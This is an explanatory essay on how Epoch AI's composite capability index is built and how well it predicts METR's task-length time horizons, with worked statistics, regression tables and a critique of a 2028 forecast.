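# Validating composite AI capability indices against task-length measures and external benchmarks

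## What is being compared, and what would count as validation?

A composite AI capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Forecasters use these indices to measure how fast AI is improving, and companies and journalists use them to rank products. Validating an index means checking its values against something measured in another way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One measure to check it against is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time.

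An index is needed because single benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Benchmarks also fail to separate models that score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

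The dataset in that paper also has many gaps: it covers 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, so two models may have few or no benchmarks in common. Averaging the available scores would favour models tested on easy material, and a score means little unless one knows how hard the test was. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but 19% on FrontierMath.

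The ECI puts all these results on one scale, but the scale has no units. An ECI of 150 does not correspond to any particular task or amount of work. Epoch AI describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves and recommends comparing models with each other. A time horizon of two hours is easier to explain because it refers to a familiar amount of work, which is part of the appeal of linking the two measures.

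### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index rests on one equation, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of AI model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases above difficulty, and falls towards 0% as capability drops below it.

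The slope, α_b, sets how quickly this happens. It reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a modest gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same increase takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a much narrower range.

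An example with invented scores shows how a shared benchmark links two AI models. Suppose model A scores 25% on ARC-AGI and model B scores 72%. Solving the equation for capability gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α for a score s. That puts A at 145.4 − 1.10/0.21, or about 140.2, and B at 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 149.9. Now suppose B also scores 30% on a newer, harder benchmark that nobody has run on A. If other models' results put that benchmark's slope at 0.10, its difficulty must be about 158.4. A's expected score on it is then σ(0.10 × (140.2 − 158.4)), or about 14%. A third model whose only result is 50% on the newer benchmark would have a capability of 158.4, on the same scale as A, although the two have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching" benchmarks together.

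In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer has to find everything at once. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted these values step by step to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and still uses this older method for part of the work, gives the quantity to minimise:

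Σ(predicted − observed)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα_b² + ΣD_b² + ΣC_m²)

The first sum adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, as in ordinary least squares. The rest is regularisation, a small penalty on large values. Without it, an AI model with a perfect score on every benchmark would have no finite best estimate, because raising its capability would always bring the prediction closer to 100%. M is the number of AI models and B is the number of benchmarks. Each model has one unknown and each benchmark has two, and the fit loses two degrees of freedom because of the scale.

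The equation contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Doubling all of them and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, and they have to be chosen (the penalty slightly favors some choices, but that preference has no meaning). Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability score of 1.81, and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

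For the public index, Epoch AI chose two anchor models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The conversion is a straight line:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Using the two capability scores just given as anchors, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 at high effort has a capability score of 2.51 in the paper, which converts to an ECI score of 146.7. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which comes from a later fit with more benchmarks, o3 has a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The closeness of the two figures suggests that the score is stable, but it is little evidence that the score is correct, because this check compares the index with itself.

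Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian version of the same equation. It starts from wide, flat prior distributions for capability and difficulty, lets each benchmark have its own noise level, and produces a range of plausible values for each AI model instead of a single best guess. The published ECI is the mean of that range. The two anchor models are fixed and have no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Neither version uses release dates or the computing power used in training, so the index's steady rise over the years is not built into the equation.

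Too few scores can still produce a bad estimate, so Ho and colleagues dropped any AI model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now has a stricter rule, which requires at least four of a model's scores to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores near 0 or 1 are less useful because a score of 0.99, for example, is compatible with almost any capability well above the benchmark's difficulty. New benchmarks have the same problem when nearly all models still fail them. The scores then lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

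Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models with a published value. Epoch AI adjusts the scores before the fit. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make 25% count as zero, and a raw 70% becomes 60%. It also raises scores on benchmarks with known errors, since a model can answer a faulty question correctly only by luck. If a model has several results on the same benchmark, for instance from different effort settings, Epoch AI uses only the highest, so the index leans towards the model's best performance.

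Epoch AI describes the method as item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models behind many educational tests. The equation fits that description, but standard IRT uses each test-taker's result on each question to estimate that question's difficulty. The ECI uses one average per benchmark, so the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, become one percentage. Ho and colleagues made this choice because question-level results do not exist for many benchmarks. They acknowledge that if somebody split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, it would count nearly double, although the underlying answers would be the same.

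### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's task-length measure starts with how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions, in more than 800 sessions totalling 2,529 hours. METR had no human timing for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

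The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the length is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, whereas an ordinary average would give 75. The geometric mean treats "twice as slow" and "twice as fast" as equal deviations, which suits a scale running from seconds to hours.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is an AI model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. METR turns every attempt into a success or a failure, and then fits a curve for each agent separately:

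p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this equation, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two lengths, √(15 × 240), or 60 minutes. With time measured in doublings, β is about 0.6. The 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, at about 12 minutes. This fivefold difference is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

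The resulting figure is a human duration, and the AI model may take far less time, or more, to do the same work. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3 at about 110 minutes, yet o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless opens by describing the horizon roughly as the longest task a model can manage, before giving the correct procedure. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks (TH1.0) to 228 (TH1.1), and a comparison should not treat values from the two versions as equivalent.

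METR's equation looks much like Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The ECI is therefore compared with the *logarithm* of the time horizon, because equal steps in ECI should correspond to equal multiples of task length. At the index's launch, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling. The main difference is that the ECI estimates difficulty from the AI models' own scores, while METR's method uses the time a human takes to do the task. A smaller difference is that the slope belongs to the benchmark in Epoch AI's equation and to the agent in METR's.

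Task-length measures are based on the time professionals need for software work, while a composite index is built from AI scores on geography quizzes, mathematics competitions and reading tests. There is no mathematical reason why the two should agree, so agreement between them would be informative.

### Other composite indices

The ECI is one of several attempts to reduce many scores to a few. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a firm that tests AI models independently, uses a plain weighted average. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...*, version 4.0 gives equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general group. The new version replaced three older tests with three new ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 even though no model had become worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's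 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later gave a leading score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is not comparable to GPT-5's 150 on the ECI.

Principal component analysis takes a table of AI models' benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum for the variation that remains, and so on. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied this to language models in 2024 and found that a handful of components explain much of the variation. Greg Burnham did the same in 2025 with essentially the data behind the ECI. His first component was roughly what the ECI captures. His second, which he called "Claudiness", identified models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

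Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has published the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. A third-party summary titled *Epoch AI* says Anthropic's version draws on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though the equation is the same. Because an index depends on its benchmarks as well as its formula, evidence for one version only partly applies to another.

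### Kinds of validity

Psychologists have argued for over a century about what intelligence tests measure, and they distinguish several meanings of "valid". These distinctions apply quite well to AI.

Convergent validity is agreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing. If AI models with a higher ECI also have longer time horizons, that is convergent evidence, and Ho and colleagues reported a close fit between the two, with an R² of 0.85. Such evidence is stronger when the two measures arose more independently. If developers trained their models heavily on tidy, automatically scored problems, scores on the ECI's benchmarks and METR's tasks might rise together without a matching rise in usefulness elsewhere. The agreement would then be real but would be weak evidence of general ability.

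Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome that matters in its own right, such as whether an AI model can finish work that somebody needs. Kwa and colleagues ran a small test of the time horizon's criterion validity by giving AI agents issues from METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these issues as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. So a one-hour horizon predicts something about real work, but an employer who takes it to mean an hour of an experienced colleague's work will expect too much.

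The broadest notion is construct validity, or whether a measure captures the property that people take it to measure. For the ECI that property is general capability, and the equation assumes that one number can describe it. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true, and Burnham's second component is a sign of what one number leaves out. The time horizon has a similar problem, because a model's horizon depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a desktop by looking at the screen, 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. If the ECI matches METR's figures closely, the reason may be that both capture general capability, or that the ECI's benchmarks happen to favour the kind of work METR tests.

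### Overlap, residuals and R²

A comparison can use only the AI models that have a value on both measures. This overlap sample is usually small. Ho and colleagues found fewer than five models in common with METR's results for 20 of the 38 benchmarks in their data. The sample is also not random, because METR mostly tests models at or near the frontier, and a model needs results on several benchmarks to have an ECI, which favours well-known systems.

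The usual procedure with an overlap sample is to fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the time horizon from the ECI. Residuals, the gaps between measured and fitted values, are worth examining one by one when they show a pattern. When Ho and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the values their equation predicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from software projects, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were optimising for different skills.

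R² condenses the residuals into one figure, the share of variation in one measure that the fitted line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

In an invented example, four AI models have both an ECI score and a measured task length. The best-fitting line starts at a task length of 8 minutes for an ECI of 120, and the length doubles with every 5-point increase in ECI.

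| ECI | Measured horizon (minutes) | Horizon on the fitted line (minutes) | Residual, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16 | 8 | +1 |
| 130 | 16 | 32 | −1 |
| 140 | 64 | 128 | −1 |
| 150 | 1,024 | 512 | +1 |

The measured horizons, in doublings, are 4, 4, 6 and 10, with a mean of 6. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 24 and the squared residuals to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. Even so, the line is wrong by a factor of two for every model in the table. R² is high when the errors are small compared with the total spread, and the spread is very large when horizons run from minutes to most of a day.

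The line in the table also had an unfair advantage because it was fitted to the same four models used to test it. A stricter test uses held-out data, meaning observations left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues fitted their line to about 60% of the AI models in METR's data, chosen at random, and validated it on the other 40%. On held-out data, R² can fall below zero. Suppose two new models have ECI values of 140 and 145 and measured horizons of 256 and 512 minutes. The line predicts 128 and 256. Each prediction is again wrong by a factor of two, but the two horizons now differ so little from their own mean that R² is −3. Someone who already knew that mean and guessed it for both models would have done better than the line. It therefore makes sense to report the typical error, as a multiple of task length, alongside any R².

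Leaving out a random 40% of models is still an easier test than predicting the horizon of a model that does not yet exist. Most of the omitted models will be similar in age and ability to models used to fit the line, so predicting their horizons seldom requires extrapolation.

### Is METR's measure part of the index?

These statistics mean little if the two measures share data, because an index should agree with the scores used to compute it. Ho and colleagues report that their equation reproduces benchmark scores with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results. This shows that one number per AI model summarises the scores well, but the equation was fitted to those same scores.

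An average correlates with the scores that go into it, even when those scores are unrelated to one another. If four unrelated scores have equal spread, their average correlates with each of them at 1/√4, or 0.5. With eight scores, the correlation is 0.35. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but its agreement with the benchmarks it includes is also inflated, most of all for AI models with few results.

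Whether METR's time horizon is independent of the index depends on the date of the index. The 38 benchmarks in the paper by Ho and colleagues do not include any METR task suite, so the time horizon was an outside measure in their comparison. Epoch AI's published list of 59 benchmarks for a September 2026 fit, however, includes METR Time Horizons among its external sources. Comparing that version of the index with METR's figures is therefore partly circular. This could affect every AI model in the comparison, since each must have a METR result, which could have entered its ECI.

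The size of the effect is hard to determine. The METR entry is one of 59 benchmarks, but its weight in an AI model's index value depends on how many results that model has. In the 2025 data the average was about seven, and for a model close to the minimum of four, a good part of the value could come from METR. The weight also depends on the slope and noise that the fit assigns to the METR entry, and on how Epoch AI converts a horizon in minutes to the 0-to-1 scale that the equation needs, which is not explained in the list. Refitting the index without the METR entry would remove the effect, and that version could then be compared with the horizons. Otherwise, one can use index values from before METR's results were added.

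Even an index that excludes METR's entry partly overlaps with METR's work. SWE-bench Verified has been among the ECI's inputs since the 2025 paper, and Kwa and colleagues used the same benchmark as an outside check on the trend in time horizons. A model that is unusually good at repairing software will tend to do well on both measures. The overlap is not strictly circular, because the results come from different tasks, but it makes agreement on software much less surprising than agreement on, say, the quality of legal advice would be.

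## How is the index fitted to task lengths?

The regression by Ho and colleagues is the cleanest comparison to start with, because their capability scores did not draw on METR's results. Their straight line, which had an R² of 0.85, predicts the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability score and corresponds to this formula:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the capability score on the paper's own scale, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

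Ho and colleagues do not list the shared models, but a footnote implies that there were about 26. It says that a few single benchmarks predicted horizons better than the index did, with at most 13 data points each, "around half" of what the capability score had. The random 60/40 split would then put roughly 16 models in the fit and 10 in the validation. The same footnote uses the phrase "test R²", which suggests that the 0.85 describes the ten or so validation models, although the paper does not say so. The data end on 17 November 2025 and the main analysis starts in 2023, which excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models METR has measured. The horizons in the fit come from TH1.0, because METR did not release its revised suite until January 2026.

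The formula also has no stated unit. Epoch AI describes METR's horizons as times in minutes or hours, but only minutes make sense here. The formula gives 3.8 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a capability score of 1.60, and METR measured that model's horizon at 5.4 minutes on TH1.0. The formula must also refer to the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizons are much shorter and would fall far below the line.

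### What a straight line claims

Time horizons range from a few minutes to several hours, so the longest would dominate a fit to raw minutes. Missing a five-hour horizon by an hour would count for far more than predicting eight minutes for a model whose horizon is four, though the second error is proportionally much larger. A straight line fitted to raw minutes would also predict negative horizons for weak models. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon avoids both problems, because errors are then measured as ratios and predicted horizons are always positive.

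A straight line on this scale implies that a given gain in capability always multiplies task length by the same amount. A gain of 0.1 units multiplies the horizon by 1.45, whether it started at four minutes or two hours, and a gain of one unit multiplies it by 40.

The line also makes a claim about the tasks. Matching the 50% points of the index's equation and METR's equation gives the difficulty that the line assigns to a task lasting t minutes:

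D(t) = (ln t + 4.58) / 3.69

A one-minute task has a difficulty of 1.24 on the paper's scale, a one-hour task 2.35, and an eight-hour task 2.91. Going from one minute to one hour therefore adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to sixty hours. That may be roughly true for software tasks, but neither method guarantees it. Epoch AI warns that even if the ECI is linear, other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units.

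A line for 50% horizons does not automatically carry over to other success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the conversion:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β, the steepness of the success curve, is the same for every AI model, the 80% horizons lie on a parallel line and grow by the same multiple for each index point. If stronger models have steeper or flatter curves than weaker ones, the two lines have different slopes.

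### How well the formula reproduces METR's values

Ho and colleagues give capability scores for 17 well-known models. For six of them, the table below compares the horizons predicted by the formula with those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which has values for both suites. Each factor is the measured horizon divided by the predicted one, so a factor of 2 means that METR measured a horizon twice as long as predicted.

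| AI model | Capability score | Formula (minutes) | TH1.0 (minutes) | Factor | TH1.1 (minutes) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.44 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 1.51 | 60 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 2.00 | 101 | 2.35 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 0.87 | 121 | 1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | 1.01 | – | – |
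| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 0.76 | 214 | 1.18 |

The formula predicts the right order of magnitude for every model, over a range in which horizons grow more than twentyfold. Its largest error is for Claude Opus 4, and both Claude models do better on METR's tasks than their scores would suggest. The typical error (the root mean square of the logarithmic residuals, converted back) is a factor of about 1.5 on TH1.0 and 1.6 on TH1.1. The TH1.0 comparison is not a fully independent test, because some of these models were probably used to fit the line.

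Six models may not be a representative sample, but the published R² points to an error of about the same size. An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance in log horizons unexplained, so the standard deviation of the residuals is √0.15, or 39%, of the standard deviation of the log horizons. METR lists TH1.0 values for ten models released between 2023 and the paper's cut-off date. Their horizons typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about three, and 39% of that distance on a log scale is again a factor of about 1.5.

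TH1.0 values have changed a little. Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes, almost exactly what the formula predicts, but METR's January 2026 table lists 94 minutes for the same suite.

Capability estimates also change. Epoch AI fits the index jointly to all its data, so a new benchmark or model can shift the values of models whose own results have not changed. Claude Opus 4's score of 2.26 converts to an ECI of about 140.7, but Epoch AI's September 2026 table puts it at 143.0. With the newer value, the 2025 formula predicts 61 minutes instead of 43, and the error factor on TH1.0 falls from 2.0 to 1.4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Some of the original error may therefore have come from the capability estimates. But the September index also uses METR's horizons as an input, which could have moved both Claude models closer to the line.

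### How many index points equal one doubling?

The slope of the line gives an exchange rate between the two scales. A doubling of the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188 capability units. At about 24 ECI points per unit, the exchange rate is about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, and the formula can be rewritten for the public index:

time horizon ≈ 8.2 minutes × 2^((ECI − 130) / 4.5)

Epoch AI gave a figure of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon at launch, and the small difference between that and 4.5 compounds. Over the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the horizon becomes 16 times as long at 5 points per doubling and about 22 times as long at 4.5.

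Both figures are within the uncertainty of the regression. If the fit used 16 models and the R² among them was also 0.85, the standard error of the slope is about 11% of its value. A 95% interval for the exchange rate then runs from roughly 3.6 to 5.9 points.

Newer data make it possible to check whether the rate has moved. Seven models have an ECI value in Epoch AI's September 2026 table and horizons on both of METR's suites in the January table. They are the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023 (Epoch AI lists the later one as GPT-4 Turbo), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary least squares gives these rates:

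| Data | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Formula of Ho and colleagues, TH1.0 | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI's figure at launch | about 5 |
| September 2026 ECI and TH1.0, seven models | 5.0 |
| September 2026 ECI and TH1.1, same seven models | 3.9 |
| September 2026 ECI and TH1.1, only the five models from 2025 | 4.3 |

The rate changed because METR changed its task suite. The third and fourth rows use the same models and index values and differ only in the horizons. TH1.1 lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR found a matching change in its own trend, where the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

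The fit is fragile because it uses only seven models and depends heavily on the two old GPT-4 versions, which score about 16 points below the other five. GPT-4o, which falls in that gap, provides a rough check. METR measured it at 5 to 6 minutes on the new tasks, and the TH1.1 line predicts about 6.

The horizons in the January table also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Even if it shortened the horizons of all five 2025 models by the full 20% and left those of the GPT-4 versions unchanged, the rate would rise only from 3.9 to 4.1 points.

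These rates are better suited to predicting a model's horizon from its ECI than the reverse, because a regression that predicts ECI from the horizon has a different slope when the correlation is imperfect. If the R² for the whole sample was 0.85, a model with twice the horizon of another should have an ECI only about 3.8 points higher (0.85 × 4.5). Using the 4.5-point rate to convert a METR result into an expected ECI will therefore exaggerate the gap between the two models.

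### Doubling times and the forecast for 2028

In the fitted formula, task length doubles with each 0.188-unit rise in the index. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Dividing 0.55 by 0.188 gives 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. This matches the doubling time of around 4 months in a footnote, but the main text gives around 5 months. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, at the bottom of the confidence interval. The main text may have used the rounder rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, which gives 4.6 months.

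A doubling time obtained this way is sensitive to both the index's growth rate and the number of points per doubling. When Ho and colleagues include the sparse data from before 2023, growth falls to 0.42 units a year and the doubling time rises to 5.4 months. For the period since September 2024, Epoch AI reports frontier growth of 14 ECI points a year. That makes horizons about 7 times as long each year if a doubling takes 5.0 points, or 12 times as long if it takes 3.9.

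The paper converts its capability forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Whether the formula gives this result depends on the capability score used and the assumed length of a week. According to the main text, three more years at 0.55 units a year will add 1.65 units and bring the frontier to about 4.4. However, adding 1.65 to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 4.30, and an appendix mentions 4.5.

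| Capability score in October 2028 | Horizon in hours | In weeks of 168 hours | In weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 (GPT-5 plus 1.65) | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.4 (main text) | 1,923 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 4.5 (appendix) | 2,781 | 16.6 | 70 |

The central forecast of 17 weeks follows only from the appendix's score, and only if a week has 168 hours. The ends of the interval can be reproduced from GPT-5's score of 2.65. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year gives scores of 4.00 and 4.66, which convert to 2.6 and 30 weeks, exactly as printed. The same calculation with the central growth rate gives 8 weeks, about half the published central forecast. Rounding in the published coefficients is far too small to account for the difference. Perhaps Ho and colleagues took the centre from their fitted trend line and the ends from GPT-5's score, but they do not explain it.

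The choice of week matters even more to a reader. A time horizon measures human working time, but the forecast's 17 weeks are calendar weeks of 168 hours. They total 2,856 hours, or about 71 weeks of a full-time job. A reader who takes the forecast to mean four months of an employee's work will underestimate it by a factor of four. With the score of 4.30, the forecast would be about 33 working weeks.

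The interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks reflects uncertainty in how fast capability grows, but not in the line relating capability to horizon. The forecast extends that line 1.65 units beyond GPT-5, more than the full 1.25-unit range of scores in the paper's table, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5. If the shared models had an average score of around 2.2 and the slope is as uncertain as estimated above, uncertainty in the slope alone adds a factor of about six in either direction.

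### The line and a single new model

Suppose a developer releases an AI model with an ECI of 150, and someone wants to predict its time horizon. The line gives one number, but there are two kinds of uncertainty around it. A confidence band covers uncertainty about the line itself, that is, about the typical horizon of models with that ECI. A prediction interval covers the horizon of one particular model, which will usually not lie on the line even if the line is exactly right. For an ordinary regression, the two standard errors at an index value x are:

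line: s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

In these formulas, s is the standard deviation of the residuals, n is the number of models, x̄ is their mean index value, and S is the sum of their squared deviations from that mean. The extra 1 in the second formula represents the scatter of individual models and, unlike the other terms, does not shrink with more data.

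For the seven-model fit on TH1.1, s is 0.31 doublings, or a factor of 1.24. Converted to hours, the 95% intervals are:

| ECI | Horizon on the line | Confidence band | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.4 hours | 3.2 to 5.8 | 2.3 to 8.2 |
| 160 | 26 hours | 16 to 42 | 12 to 54 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the line stays straight and that the index values are exact, and because they come from an edition of the index that includes METR's results.

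GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate the scatter in the fit. Their ECIs are 150.00 and 149.97, so a formula that uses only the ECI would predict nearly the same time horizon for both. METR measured 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, and 138 and 289 minutes on TH1.0.

The lower row of the table is hard to test now. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both have an ECI above 160 in Epoch AI's September table, but most of the prediction interval lies above 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements in that range are unreliable with the current tasks.

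The formula of Ho and colleagues has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so the error in minutes or hours grows with the predicted horizon. The range is 2.5 to 5.6 minutes around GPT-4's predicted 3.8 minutes and 2 to 4.5 hours around GPT-5's three hours. It would be 27 to 60 hours around a predicted horizon of 40 hours. About two thirds of models should fall within such a range if the residuals are roughly normal on the log scale. A 95% prediction interval is wider, at about a factor of 2.5 each way near the middle of the data, so the interval for a prediction of three hours is 1.2 to 7.5 hours.

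A factor of 1.5 in task length is 0.58 doublings, or only about 2.6 ECI points. At the growth rate in the paper, the frontier gains that much in two and a half months. The formula can therefore estimate quite well when a level of capability is reached, but still be a poor guide to whether a particular model can handle a two-hour or a four-hour job.

Ranges like these are symmetrical in ratios but not in hours. The 1.2-to-7.5-hour interval extends 1.8 hours below the prediction and 4.5 hours above it. The line also predicts the median horizon rather than the mean, because the exponential of an average logarithm is smaller than the average of the original values. With a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the mean is about 9% higher than the median. This correction is small, but anyone adding up expected task lengths over many models would need it.

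Forecasting a future model's horizon adds uncertainty because its ECI is unknown too. Epoch AI calculates a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index, then adding the scatter of individual models around each trend. For 1 January 2027, the trend value is 170 and the interval runs from 166.2 to 176.4. At 5.0 points per doubling, the horizon at the top of that interval is about four times as long as the horizon at the bottom. At 3.9 points, it is about six times as long. The scatter of horizons around the regression line adds further uncertainty.

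Even a small revision to the index visibly changes the time horizon it implies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, while the September 2026 table lists it at 153.06. At 4.5 index points per doubling of the horizon, this 0.93-point drop shortens the implied horizon by about 13%.

METR's horizons are also inexact. METR (2026) reports that their error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A gap of 1.5 between formula and measurement could therefore come from METR's measurement, the capability score, or a real difference in what the two measures capture.

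## What can a fit on so few shared models show?

Ho and colleagues also checked whether their capability score predicts time horizons better than a single benchmark does. For each benchmark, they fitted a line using the logit of the benchmark score, ln(s/(1 − s)), in place of the capability score. If the data contain only one benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, their equation gives this logit as the model's capability. The check therefore compares an estimate of capability from one benchmark with an estimate from many.

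GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the capability score and 0.97 for FrontierMath. The median across 18 benchmarks was 0.62, and two of them, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, had negative values. The other 20 benchmarks shared too few models with METR's data for a fit.

The capability score ranks seventh out of 19 predictors, behind six benchmarks. But each of the six had at most about half as many shared models as the capability score, and FrontierMath had only about ten. Ho and colleagues suspect that FrontierMath's high figure may come from this shortage of data.

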